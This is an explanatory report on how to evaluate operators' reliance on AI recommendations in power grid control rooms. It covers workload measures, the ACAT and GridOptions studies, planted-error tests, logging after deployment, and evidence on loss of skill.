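Evaluators should report the average result across the worst 5% of scenarios (called the *expected shortfall* in finance) and the single worst result. They should also describe what happened in each severe case, including what the AI recommended and what the operator did. Reporting results for each scenario can reveal new kinds of failure that a net figure hides. For example, if the AI prevents eight limit violations but causes three in scenarios that operators handled safely without it, the net figure shows only an improvement of five.

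A random sample of 100 scenarios will often contain no severe cases, and it has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 scenarios. Evaluators need to add difficult scenarios deliberately and report them separately, because including them in the average would overstate how common severe conditions are. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a recommendation from research to test people with good, mediocre and poor AI performance. Near misses, such as lines that reach 98% of their limit, are more common than violations and show sooner whether operators are working with smaller margins.

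### Measuring workload

The NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) is the most widely used workload questionnaire. Operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration, usually after a task. The raw score is the average of the six ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. For the weighted score, operators also compare every pair of items and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Each item's weight is the number of times they chose it, and the 15 comparisons give:

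*weighted score = sum of (rating × weight) / 15*

| | Mental demand | Physical demand | Time pressure | Performance | Effort | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 70 | 10 | 80 | 30 | 65 | 45 |
| Weight | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The raw score is 50 and the weighted score 65, so evaluators must not compare raw scores with weighted ones. *Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025), a review of the questionnaire, recommends the raw version because weighting adds little. Evaluators should also report the six ratings separately. If the AI lowered this operator's time pressure from 80 to 50 but raised frustration from 45 to 75, the raw score would still be 50. The performance item needs particular care because it runs from good to poor, while the others run from low to high.

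Workload scores are hard to interpret on their own. Babaei and colleagues cite an average of 42 across 556 papers, but the average varied with the technology and the setting. People who only waited scored 12 and 15 in two samples. Ratings also do not rise in proportion to workload, so a score of 80 does not mean a third more workload than a score of 60.

One rating at the end of a shift can also miss a short overload. SafeTeam Consortium's *Human-Machine Collaboration in Operations and Performance Monitoring* (2025), an aviation guide, describes a simpler method in which people rate their workload from 1 to 5 every two to five minutes. An operator who gives nine ratings of 2 and one of 5 averages only 2.3, but the 5 may have come when a dangerous recommendation appeared.

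A *secondary task* measures how much capacity the operator has to spare. For example, operators might press a button whenever they hear a tone. If they take 0.6 seconds with the AI and 0.9 seconds without it, the AI has probably freed some of their attention. The type of task matters, because two visual tasks compete more than a visual and an auditory one. The extra task also adds work, so evaluators could instead time something operators already do, such as acknowledging routine alarms.

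Operators' response times to the AI's advice are easy to log but ambiguous. An operator may take four minutes because they are overloaded or because they are checking the recommendation carefully.

*Heart rate variability*, the variation in the time between heartbeats, often falls under mental strain. *Impact of a Decision-Support Interface on Mental Workload and Stress*, a randomized trial of a tool for ambulance crews, combines NASA-TLX with a common measure of this variation, the *root mean square of successive differences*. Real measurements use many more heartbeats, but if four successive intervals last 800, 840, 810 and 850 milliseconds, the differences are 40, −30 and 40, and the square root of the average of their squares is about 37 milliseconds.

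### When workload measures disagree

Questionnaires and physiological measures of workload sometimes agree. *Sensitivity of the Spatial Distribution of Fixations* cites a study of 22 nuclear plant operators in which both indicated a higher workload during a simulated severe accident. But according to *Dose-dependent cardiac autonomic dysregulation under classroom crowding*, correlations between NASA-TLX and heart rate variability are typically only 0.10 to 0.30. Even at 0.30, one measure explains 9% of the variation in the other. The correlations are low partly because the questionnaire summarizes a whole task, while heart rate variability changes within seconds or minutes.

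Workload may also not be a single quantity that all these measures can capture. In *What do subjective workload scales really measure?*, Matthews, De Winter and Hancock (2019) describe simulations, including one of nuclear plant control, in which harder tasks always raised reported workload but produced different physical responses. In some cases heart rate variability rose instead of falling. In *Psychophysiological Metrics For Workload Are Demand-Sensitive But Multifactorial*, Reinerman-Jones, Matthews and Barber (2014) likewise found no general workload factor in their measurements, and they advise caution in assessing individual operators.

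Reported workload is also an unreliable guide to performance. Matthews and colleagues compared the two in ten tasks, and people who reported a higher workload performed worse in only four. Strained operators may keep making good decisions for a while by trying harder. Poor performance may also lead people to report a higher workload.

Averaging a questionnaire score with a heart measurement would be hard to defend, so evaluators should choose a main workload measure before the test, based on what they need to know. For example, a secondary task measures more directly than NASA-TLX whether an operator could handle another alarm. Evaluators can then use the other measures to help interpret the result.

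### When low workload is a warning

Reducing workload is a common reason to buy an AI assistant, but workload may also fall because operators check less. Suppose that with the AI, the average NASA-TLX score drops from 55 to 30 and the time spent on each recommendation drops from six minutes to two. If simulating a switching action takes three minutes, operators who decide in two cannot have done it. The same low score would be a good result if the assistant had run the simulation for them and they still caught the planted errors. In an evaluation at TenneT, operators reported almost no workload, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much they checked.

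Having too little to do can harm performance. The SafeTeam guide describes a simulator study in which pilots' minds wandered more at higher levels of automation when they did not have to interact with the system, although they could have used the time to plan the flight. Evaluators should therefore not set a pass mark that rewards the lowest possible workload. They can log whether operators use the time they save to examine other possible failures, open the AI's evidence or do nothing related to the grid.

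Evaluators can also test how operators respond when a quiet period ends. For example, one group could work steadily for 40 minutes while another watches the AI handle everything, and then line D could overload for both. If the first group notices after an average of four minutes and the second after seven, the three-minute delay is longer than the two-minute margin in the earlier override example, so the second group would, on average, be too late to save the line.

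## Two evaluations with power grid operators

Two published evaluations tested AI recommendations with people who know how to run a power grid. A US laboratory compared one engineer's decisions with and without an experimental tool, and the grid company TenneT evaluated GridOptions with all eight of the tool's users. Both organizations helped develop the tools they tested.

### ACAT at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory

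ACAT, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool, recommends how to prepare a grid for the loss of a line or transformer. It compares the grid's current state with known stable states, works out a series of actions that would bring the grid to one of them, and uses a neural network to check whether those actions would cause new problems. Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tested ACAT when it was at level 3 of 9 on the technology readiness scale and worked on only one model grid with a fixed layout.

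COVID restrictions and the time required limited the study in *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) to one participant. The paper describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control room operation. He had never worked with the test grid. Operators on shift rely heavily on knowledge of their own network, so he probably had more to gain from advice than they would.

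The engineer worked in a replica of a utility control room at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). He could try out actions on one console, and he carried them out on a simulated live grid on another. After training, he faced seven scenarios: three easy, three medium and one hard. In each, losing one component would overload lines or push voltages outside their limits, and in the hard one it could black out the grid. He solved every scenario once with ACAT's advice and once without it, on different days, and repeated three of them without ACAT. He could consult a paper operations manual throughout.

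The researchers timed each trial and calculated two penalties. The *action penalty* rises with each switching action and each change in a power station's output, because these cost money or put equipment at risk. The *system penalty* adds up how far the grid's components remain outside their limits. After each trial, the engineer rated his workload and filled in a version of Madsen and Gregor's trust questionnaire about either ACAT or the written procedures. The researchers also recorded his heartbeat with a body-worn sensor and interviewed him.

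The table leaves out the three repeated trials and gives action penalties for the simulated live console.

| Scenario | Difficulty | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Action penalty without ACAT | Action penalty with ACAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOA LIGHTLOAD-HIGHVOLT | Easy | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| WOA LIGHTLOAD-HIGHVOLT | Easy | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| WOA TANNRS-SORENS | Easy | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
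| SOA KANAWH-CABINC | Medium | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| NOA EASTLI-MUSKNG | Medium | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| WOA OLIVE IROL 2 | Medium | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| SOA CA SOLUTION FAILURE | Hard | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

KANAWH-CABINC looks like the best evidence for ACAT. The action penalty fell from about 369 to 182, and the engineer removed every violation both times. But he took 918 seconds instead of 468, and ran more checks to confirm the recommendation. The operations manual allowed 15 minutes (900 seconds) to correct the most serious low-voltage problems, so the lower-penalty solution would have been 18 seconds late if that limit had applied here.

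### Practice and memory in the ACAT results

The order of the trials makes these results hard to interpret. In NOA LIGHTLOAD-HIGHVOLT, the time fell from 591 seconds to zero with ACAT, and the system penalty from about 113 to 8, but ACAT apparently played no part in this. The engineer had found the better solution during a second run without ACAT, and he entered it from memory when the scenario came up a third time. On average, he was slightly faster with ACAT over all seven scenarios in the table (467 seconds against 485), but slower with it if this scenario is excluded (544 against 467).

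Practice can also make ACAT look worse than it is. In at least four scenarios, the engineer had ACAT on his first attempt. He was slower with it in three of these, as one would expect of someone new to the problem.

In KANAWH-CABINC, he had already solved the problem once before he saw ACAT's advice. When he repeated the scenario without ACAT, he took only 150 seconds and the action penalty was 285. He could therefore save 84 of the 187 points without advice on the screen, through practice or by remembering what ACAT had suggested. The other 103 points may be due to ACAT, or he may have chosen a different plan that day. Wenskovitch and colleagues found no correlation between penalties and the order of trials, and they conclude that ACAT objectively helped him in this scenario, but one pair of trials is not enough to support that conclusion.

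The engineer's ratings of his own performance did not reveal his mistakes. In WOA OLIVE IROL 2 with ACAT, he found a plan on the study console that removed every violation. He then left out a step on the live console because he was confident the grid did not need it, and the system penalty rose from zero to 79. He still gave his performance the highest possible rating, as he did in every scenario.

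### Why the engineer ignored ACAT

In five of the seven scenarios, the engineer trusted ACAT less than the written procedures on every part of the questionnaire. His average trust in these scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 out of 5 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. After his first trial, he rated ACAT about as reliable, competent and understandable as the procedures, but his ratings of ACAT soon dropped.

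His comments explain the low scores. ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number (a bus is a connection point in the grid model), whereas operators know substations by name. He had to translate each recommendation before he could use it, and he reported that interpreting ACAT's results took longer than carrying out a solution without it. ACAT also too often recommended *load shedding* (cutting off customers), which operators treat as a last resort. He managed without load shedding in every scenario. ACAT seldom proposed raising a power station's output and never proposed switching lines or starting idle power stations.

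His distrust may therefore have been well calibrated. Wenskovitch and colleagues describe his behaviour as disuse, but they did not classify the recommendations as right or wrong beforehand, so the study cannot show which of those he disregarded were right.

The workload measures were inconclusive about whether ACAT made the job harder. His NASA-TLX ratings were similar with and without it, while heart rate variability suggested a higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios. In KANAWH-CABINC, he rated the work as more demanding with ACAT, but his heart data indicated more strain without it.

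One participant is enough to find a fault like the one with the bus numbers. Anyone can confirm it by looking at the screen, and the developers can fix it without knowing how many operators it would slow down. But a test with one person cannot show how often operators would ignore ACAT or how much time they would lose, because the results mix the tool's effect with that person's habits. More trials with the same person would not have helped much, because at the correlation of 0.2 from the earlier sample size examples, they can never provide more information than five independent trials.

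### PNNL's later work

Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*, report experiments in which operations engineering staff used an AI recommender on the same test grid. The paper compares penalties for continuous adjustments, such as changes in a power station's output. With the AI, the engineers did at least as well as without it in 57% of scenarios and worse in the other 43%. They did better than the AI alone in 83%. The engineers seem to have improved on the AI's plans more reliably than the AI improved on theirs. These percentages could come from very few trials, since four out of seven is 57% and five out of six is 83%. The penalty measures how much people changed the grid, so a low score does not show that they caught dangerous advice.

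According to PNNL's *Black Lightning*, one of the broader aims of the project behind the pilot was to explore ways to reduce the impact of errors on trust in AI. This is different from helping operators catch errors, and could even interfere with it. If ACAT keeps recommending unnecessary load shedding, operators should trust it less in those situations.

### GridOptions at TenneT

GridOptions proposes changes to the connections inside substations, like the switching action for line B, to prevent congestion that is forecast for the next 24 hours. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that grid companies have left most of this cheap flexibility unused because there are so many possible combinations of actions.

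The software looks for several different good plans instead of a single best one. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) lists its objectives, which include keeping the switching simple and keeping loads low, both in normal operation and after the loss of any one component. For example, an operator might see one plan that brings line B down to 96% of its limit with a single switching action, and another that brings it down to 88% with four. The operator then has to decide whether the extra margin is worth three more switching actions, rather than just accept or reject a recommendation.

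*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) tested GridOptions with all eight senior operators who used it. Each operator answered a questionnaire about trust in AI and worked through 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers then recorded three of the operators doing a few broader tasks on their own, and these three also rated usability and workload.

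| Measure | Score (0 to 100) | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Workload | 0.0 | 3 |
| Match with the expected interaction pattern | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 |

The task success score shows that operators could use the software. Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two asked a question about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. The tasks tested whether operators took the correct steps through the tool, so a score of 90 does not mean they chose a good plan for the grid 90% of the time.

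The trust score is hard to link to GridOptions itself, because the questionnaire also covered operators' confidence in AI decision support in general and their familiarity with it. The operators had little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but they thought AI could help them in their work.

The eight operators are the tool's entire user group, so the first two scores cover all its users. The other four scores come from only three operators. The researchers chose two of them for their excellent results on the small tasks, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the later measurements. They added a third, who had done less well, as a check. This selection was reasonable for studying how experienced users work, but it probably makes usability look better and workload look lower than they would across all eight.

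A workload score of 0.0 is also the lowest possible, so no later version could improve on it, although Viebahn and colleagues intend their results as a baseline for future tools. They did not measure workload without GridOptions, so it is unclear whether the tool reduced it. The usability ratings are more informative. The three operators rated ease of use highly but gave only 3 or 4 out of 5 for how well the tool was integrated. Leyli-abadi and colleagues likewise describe GridOptions as a standalone tool with a simple interface.

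### Measuring interaction patterns

The last two scores in the table come from the *Joint Control Framework*, a method for describing how people and automated systems work together. It places each perception, decision and action on a timeline and assigns it to one of six levels. In congestion management, the lowest level covers physical equipment such as lines and breakers. The levels above it cover, in ascending order, the details of carrying out a specific plan, general plans operators can reuse, values such as safety and efficiency, goals, and the operator's view of what kind of situation they are facing.

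Viebahn and colleagues described the use of GridOptions in 20 steps. In steps 1 to 4, the operator decides to analyze the next day's congestion, opens the tool and selects the data. In steps 5 to 10, the operator finds the congested hours and the overloaded equipment. The operator then adds the proposed plans to the screen, picks the best one and checks the loads it would produce (steps 11 to 18). In steps 19 and 20, the operator opens a drawing of the substation to see the exact switching actions.

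*Design accuracy* measures how closely operators follow the pattern the designers expected, and *consistency across users* measures how similar the operators' patterns are. Each score is 100 minus a standard deviation, so 100 means no variation. These measures can reveal a poorly designed screen. If two of three operators kept returning to the load table before choosing a plan, for example, the overview might lack something they needed.

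The scores of 100 and 99.3 show that the operators used GridOptions as its designers intended, but an operator could follow all 20 steps, choose a dangerous plan and still get a perfect score. The only deviation the researchers observed was that operators sometimes skipped steps 19 and 20 because they already knew the switching actions. Skipping them barely affected the score, and it saves time when the plan is good. But the substation drawing in those steps might be where an operator would notice that GridOptions had used an outdated breaker position.

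PNNL is working on a similar measure for operator training. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, compares the displays that an operator opens after an event, such as the loss of a generator, with the best sequence:

*content accuracy = shared steps / (shared steps + extra steps + missing steps)*

*order accuracy = largest number of shared steps in the same order / shared steps*

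Suppose the best sequence is the alarm list, the grid map, the generation display and the voltage display. An operator opens the grid map, the alarm list, the generation display and the weather forecast. This includes three of the best sequence's steps, misses one and adds one, so content accuracy is 3/5, or 60%. At most two of the three shared steps are in the same order as in the best sequence, so order accuracy is 67%. Evaluators should also report missing steps separately, because opening the weather forecast takes a few seconds, but an operator who never looks at the voltages could miss a violation.

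### TenneT's follow-up study

In *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026) used the Joint Control Framework to design a version of GridOptions that operators can direct. They listened to operators think aloud in two control room sessions and found that the operators' decisions depended strongly on the time available and the uncertainty of the forecast. They therefore proposed a different way of working for each timeframe. A day ahead, operators would explore plans for several weather forecasts. During the day, they would build up a set of plans step by step, and in an emergency they would restrict the AI's search to get one usable plan quickly.

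This study produced a prototype screen and did not test operators' decisions. It repeats the claim that offering several options reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance, but neither this study nor the 2025 evaluation tested that claim. The new design would make errors harder to trace. If an operator tells the AI to search only one region and the resulting plan overloads a line elsewhere, the fault may lie with the restriction, the search or both. Evaluators would need a log of every restriction as well as every recommendation.

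### Claims tested and untested

Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that their test included no situations where the AI would give "a less ideal solution". The evaluation therefore cannot show whether operators would recognize poor advice. They also suggest that operators might behave differently under a higher workload or if they trusted AI less.

| Claim | ACAT pilot | GridOptions evaluation |
|---|---|---|
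| Operators can use the tool | Tested with one engineer, who found serious faults | Tested with all eight users, who completed every task |
| Operators trust the tool | Tested, with low scores | Tested, with moderate scores, partly about AI in general |
| Operators understand the AI | Self-ratings only | Untested |
| Operators reject wrong advice | Unclear, because nobody had classified the advice | Untested |
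| Operators use right advice | Unclear, for the same reason | Untested |
| Operators can override an action in time | Untested | Untested |
| The tool improves decisions | Tested with one engineer, with mixed results | Untested, because there was no comparison without the tool |
| The tool reduces workload | Tested with one engineer, with conflicting results | Untested, for the same reason |

ACAT scored poorly, but it was tested more thoroughly than GridOptions. Its pilot compared work with and without the AI and measured the effects on the grid, so it could show that the AI was unhelpful. The GridOptions evaluation had the right participants but gave them no opportunity to accept a bad plan.

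### The smallest additional tests

For ACAT, the main gap is that nobody knows whether the engineer was right to ignore the advice, or whether other operators would do the same. The developers should first replace the bus numbers with substation names, because otherwise a new test would mostly measure how fast people can match numbers to substations. Experts would then use the simulator to classify ACAT's recommendation in each of the seven scenarios as right, inferior or dangerous. If the seven recommendations did not include both right and dangerous ones, the evaluators would have to replace some scenarios.

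Eight operators could then each work through all seven scenarios once, with four using ACAT in each scenario and four working without it. Each operator would have ACAT in three or four scenarios. At about ten minutes per trial, this would take each operator 70 minutes plus training. No operator would see a scenario twice, so none could solve one from memory. The 28 trials with ACAT would show whether several operators ignore correct advice and whether the tool makes a large difference to time or penalties. They would be too few to show that operators meet a 10% limit on accepting dangerous advice.

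The main gap in the GridOptions evaluation is that it did not test how users respond to poor advice. The smallest useful test would give each of the eight users a series of ordinary cases on a copy of the tool, followed by one list with a dangerous plan at the top. The experts would have to choose the dangerous plan for the test carefully, because Koster reports that operators sometimes knowingly accept a load of 100% to 120% of the usual safety limit for a short time. A plan that reaches 105% could therefore be a reasonable risk instead of an error. A plan based on an outdated breaker position would be a clearer error.

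One planted error per operator could be enough to show that the tool fails this test, but not that it passes. If operators accepted 10% of dangerous plans, three or more of the eight would choose the planted one only about 4% of the time, so three acceptances would be strong evidence that the true rate is higher. If nobody chose it, the rate could still be as high as 31%. To support a rate below 10% for these eight people, TenneT would need four planted errors per operator, or 32 in total, and no acceptances. At one error in every ten lists, each operator would need to review 40 lists, probably over several sessions.

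Recording the operators' steps would show whether those who chose the dangerous plan had opened the substation drawing. If they hadn't, TenneT could require operators to open it before they approve a plan. If they had and still missed the error, the drawing would need to change.

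## Monitoring reliance after deployment

If TenneT's eight users rejected all 32 planted errors in such a test, the result would apply only to those users, that version of GridOptions and the grid as it was at the time. All three change over time. The developer retrains the model, and new wind farms or transmission lines change which switching actions are safe, so even a model that isn't retrained can start to give worse advice. Operators may check fewer recommendations after months of good ones. They also solve fewer overloads on their own, which may make them worse at recognizing a bad solution.

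CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine government agencies on using AI in industrial control. The risks it lists include models drifting over time and staff or software bypassing safety processes. Both can develop without anyone deciding to change anything, so a control room needs continuous records as well as repeat tests.

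### What to log

The log should contain an entry for every recommendation:

| What to log | Example | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What the operator saw | Model version, proposed action, predicted load of 92%, age of the data | Whether the advice or the display was at fault |
| Times | Advice appeared at 13:30, operator opened it at 13:34 and decided at 13:41 | Whether the operator had time to judge it |
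| Other sources checked | Simulated the action, did not open the substation drawing | Whether the operator looked for errors |
| Decision | Accepted, changed, rejected, postponed or never opened | How often operators follow the advice |
| Stated reason | "Repair crew in substation" | Which information the AI lacked |
| Later outcome | Line B peaked at 94%, no line failed | Whether the AI's prediction held |

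Software does not necessarily record whether a person accepted or overrode an AI's output. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) proposes measuring how companies use AI from data their systems already produce, but it acknowledges that its format records whether the AI completed a task and not what the person did with the result.

Counting only the recommendations that operators open also understates how many go unused. If operators leave 30 of 100 recommendations unopened and override 7 of the other 70, the override rate among opened recommendations is 10%, but 37 of the 100 went unused. The log should also show when the tool was off. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (Zech, Hammes and colleagues, 2026) reports that operators of heating and lighting systems often disable an AI after it has made occupants uncomfortable, even if the developers have corrected the fault.

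Operators make some checks outside the software. An operator who phones the substation to confirm a breaker position has checked the advice well, but will appear not to have done so unless the log includes calls.

### Judging advice when nobody saw the result

The outcome is the hardest entry to complete. If an operator rejects the switching action and starts a power station instead, nobody finds out whether the switching would have worked.

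Evaluators can replay the case in a simulator. They restore the state of the grid at the time of the decision, carry out the rejected action and check the loads after the loss of each line. It makes sense to do this twice, once with the wind forecast the operator had and once with the actual wind. The first replay shows whether the advice was reasonable, and the second shows whether it would have worked. If the advice was sound and would have failed only because of an unexpected gust, the operator was lucky, and evaluators should not count the rejection as good judgment.

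A replay can repeat the AI's mistake if it uses the same outdated breaker position, so evaluators need to correct the data first. The simulator may also be wrong. In a university building, Zech and colleagues found a larger gap than expected between simulated and real results. Power flows are probably easier to simulate than heat and occupants' habits, but evaluators replaying a whole afternoon still have to guess what the operator and the neighbouring control centres would have done next.

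Experts can consider facts missing from the simulator, such as the repair crew. They should review a random sample, because the cases people remember or report are unusual. They should also judge each recommendation before learning what the operator decided and what happened afterwards, since either could influence them.

### A falling override rate

Suppose operators override 12% of the AI's 1,200 recommendations in the first year and 4% in the second. The AI may have improved, or operators may have stopped checking. Both explanations can produce exactly the same overrides:

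| | First year | Second year, if the AI improved | Second year, if operators stopped checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 48 | 16 | 16 |
| Right advice rejected | 96 | 32 | 32 |
| All overrides | 144 (12%) | 48 (4%) | 48 (4%) |
| Wrong advice accepted | 12 | 4 | 44 |
| Share of wrong advice accepted | 20% | 20% | 73% |

To tell whether the AI has improved or operators have stopped checking, evaluators have to review the recommendations that operators accepted. Reviewing the 48 overrides would not help, because they consist of 16 wrong and 32 right recommendations in either case. In a random sample of 200 of the 1,152 accepted recommendations, experts would find about one error on average if the AI had improved and about eight if operators had stopped checking. They would find three or more errors about 2% of the time in the first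 case and 99% of the time in the second.

If the experts find eight errors, operators probably accepted about 46 wrong recommendations over the year. Since they rejected another 16 wrong ones, they accepted roughly 46 of 62, or 74%. At 15 minutes per case, reviewing the 200 acceptances and all 48 overrides would take 62 hours a year.

A random sample is less likely to catch dangerous errors because they are rarer. If operators accepted five dangerous recommendations, a sample of 200 would miss all five about 39% of the time. The control room could therefore use a simulator to screen every accepted recommendation and have experts examine those it flags. It would still need the random sample to find errors that the simulator misses.

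Calmer weather could also explain the fall in the override rate. If operators override 4% of recommendations in calm weather and 44% in storms, the overall rate falls from 12% to 4% when the share of recommendations made during storms falls from a fifth to zero. Evaluators should compare periods with similar weather when looking for a change in operators' behaviour.

### Evidence on loss of skill

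Even operators who keep checking may get worse at it. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures without AI in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, but in only 22.4% of procedures without AI in the three months after.

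This was an observational study, so the patients may have differed in ways that affected the result. It also did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could have changed. However, the later group included more men, who were more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen. The average number of adenomas per procedure fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* counts it against the study that this drop was not significant, but the drop hardly contradicts the main result.

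A later trial found no loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after the use of AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI and 27.2% after its removal. For less experienced doctors, the figure rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase was not significant once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. The trial does not rule out a moderate loss, because the confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study, also calls that study's results reassuring.

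Airline pilots offer a closer comparison with grid operators, because much of their work is tracking a situation and planning ahead. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they rarely practised them. They had more trouble tracking their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigation step and recognizing failed instruments. The study did not test the same pilots before they got used to automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost.

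Experiments show that AI assistance can quickly affect how people perform without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomized trials with 1,222 people, in which AI help improved results at first, but people then performed worse without it and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who asked for AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, though weaker solvers may also have asked for help more often.

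None of these studies tested people who run infrastructure. The pilots' results suggest that diagnosis and planning are more at risk than routine control actions, and those are the skills an operator needs to reject a bad switching action. But the size of the Polish decline is a poor guide to what to expect in a control room, because a doctor examines many patients a week, while an operator in the running example receives four recommendations a shift and still does most of the job unaided. Before the tool goes live, a utility should measure how well its operators solve problems without AI, because it cannot measure that baseline later.

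New operators should be monitored separately. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people who learn a task with AI may never acquire the basic skills to oversee it. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, warns that training for essential jobs could collapse if employers assume that permanent automation is imminent. A staff-wide average could hide new operators' weak skills for years, as long as most of the staff had learned the job before the AI arrived.

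### Drills without the AI

Nuclear and aviation regulators already require recent practice. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) reports that US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep their licences active, and those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision. A similar rule for grid operators would have to count problems solved without AI, because otherwise an operator could meet it just by approving AI recommendations.

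Hiding the AI's advice on quiet days until the operator has chosen a plan can provide this practice on real shifts. The operator could then use the advice as a check. Simulator drills can cover emergencies, including the sudden loss of the AI.

Gan and Gan use a mathematical model to show why a better tool can make such drills more necessary. In their simulation, replacing a weaker automated checker with a much stronger one raises the share of errors detected from 86.8% to 99.3% while the checker works. But the organization then stops paying for routine practice, and when the checker fails, its staff detect 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% at an organization with the weaker checker. These figures depend on the model's assumptions, and the gap shrinks to six percentage points after ten periods of retraining.

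Retraining after a failure takes time, so operators need some skill in reserve. Gan and Gan give an example in which people lose 10% of their skill each period and new training takes effect after four periods. Skill that starts at the required level of 1 falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.73 before the training helps. To stay at or above 1, it has to start at 1/0.9³, or about 1.37. *AI Debris* (2026) likewise warns against assuming that people's abilities return by themselves once an organization withdraws an AI system.

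Small declines in sensitivity (*d′*) are hard to detect. Gan and Gan estimate that a test with 100 errors and 100 correct cases measures *d′* with a standard error of about 0.25. Evaluators who compare two such tests can be confident of a decline only if *d′* drops by at least about 0.7. At a false alarm rate of 5%, an operator with that drop could go from detecting half of all errors to detecting a quarter. A small control room would need to combine results from several operators and sessions to detect a smaller drop.

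Planting errors in the AI's advice during regular simulator sessions helps explain the results of these drills. If operators solve problems well alone but accept wrong advice, they are probably not checking it enough. If they do badly at both, they may have lost the skill to check it. Operators are probably more careful in simulator sessions than on a normal shift, so the control room still needs to review a sample of the recommendations they accept on shift.

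### When to test again

Some changes should prompt a new test without waiting for the next regular session:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version | Run both versions on stored cases, then plant the new version's errors in a reliance test |
| New display or explanation | Tests of understanding and reliance |
| New line, power station or operating rule | Run the AI on the changed grid, then test operators on scenarios that involve the change |
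| Fewer operators on shift, or new staff | Workload and override tests, and a full test for newcomers |
| Too many accepted errors, or a serious near miss | Add an independent check at once, then repeat the full test |

Operators' reliance needs to be retested even when an update makes the model more accurate. Suppose an update changes the AI's recommendation in 50 of 1,200 stored cases, correcting 40 errors and introducing 10. Accuracy rises from 95% to 97.5%. But if all ten new errors occur in calm weather, when operators have learned to accept every recommendation, the operators may accept all ten. If the developer reported only the higher accuracy, that would give operators no reason to check calm-weather recommendations more closely.

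A supplier that runs the model on its own servers could update it without the control room noticing. The contract should require notice of every update and let the control room keep the old version until it has finished testing the new one.

### Software that estimates operators' trust

Some researchers want software to detect misplaced trust during the work and respond immediately. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a test system that does this for a chatbot. It estimates the user's trust on a scale from 0 to 1, mainly from whether they accept each answer and partly from their ratings. It also estimates the chatbot's trustworthiness on the same scale and calculates:

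*trust gap = estimated human trust − estimated trustworthiness of the AI*

The user gets a warning to verify the output when their estimated trust is well above the system's estimated trustworthiness, and a message that the system generally performs well when it is well below. In one session, the user's estimated trust was 0.876 when the chatbot's estimated trustworthiness fell to 0.492, a gap of 0.384 against a limit of 0.06.

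Fifteen people used the system for tasks in hiring, finance or law, producing 144 logged steps. The gap exceeded the limit in 103 of them (71.5%). At that rate, a control room with four recommendations a shift would get almost three warnings, and operators would probably learn to ignore them. The warnings also had little visible effect. In 21 of the 26 steps where the system rated people's trust in the chatbot as too high and showed only a warning, its estimate of their trust stayed the same.

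Part of the problem was how Ding and colleagues calculated the gap between trust and trustworthiness. They took the chatbot's initial trustworthiness (0.925) from a general knowledge test and people's initial trust (0.658 on average) from a questionnaire. All 15 sessions therefore began with a diagnosis of too little trust, before anyone had used the chatbot. During the sessions, a hidden observer entered the evidence about the chatbot's trustworthiness by hand. Ding and colleagues say these results describe the test system, not how users behave in general.

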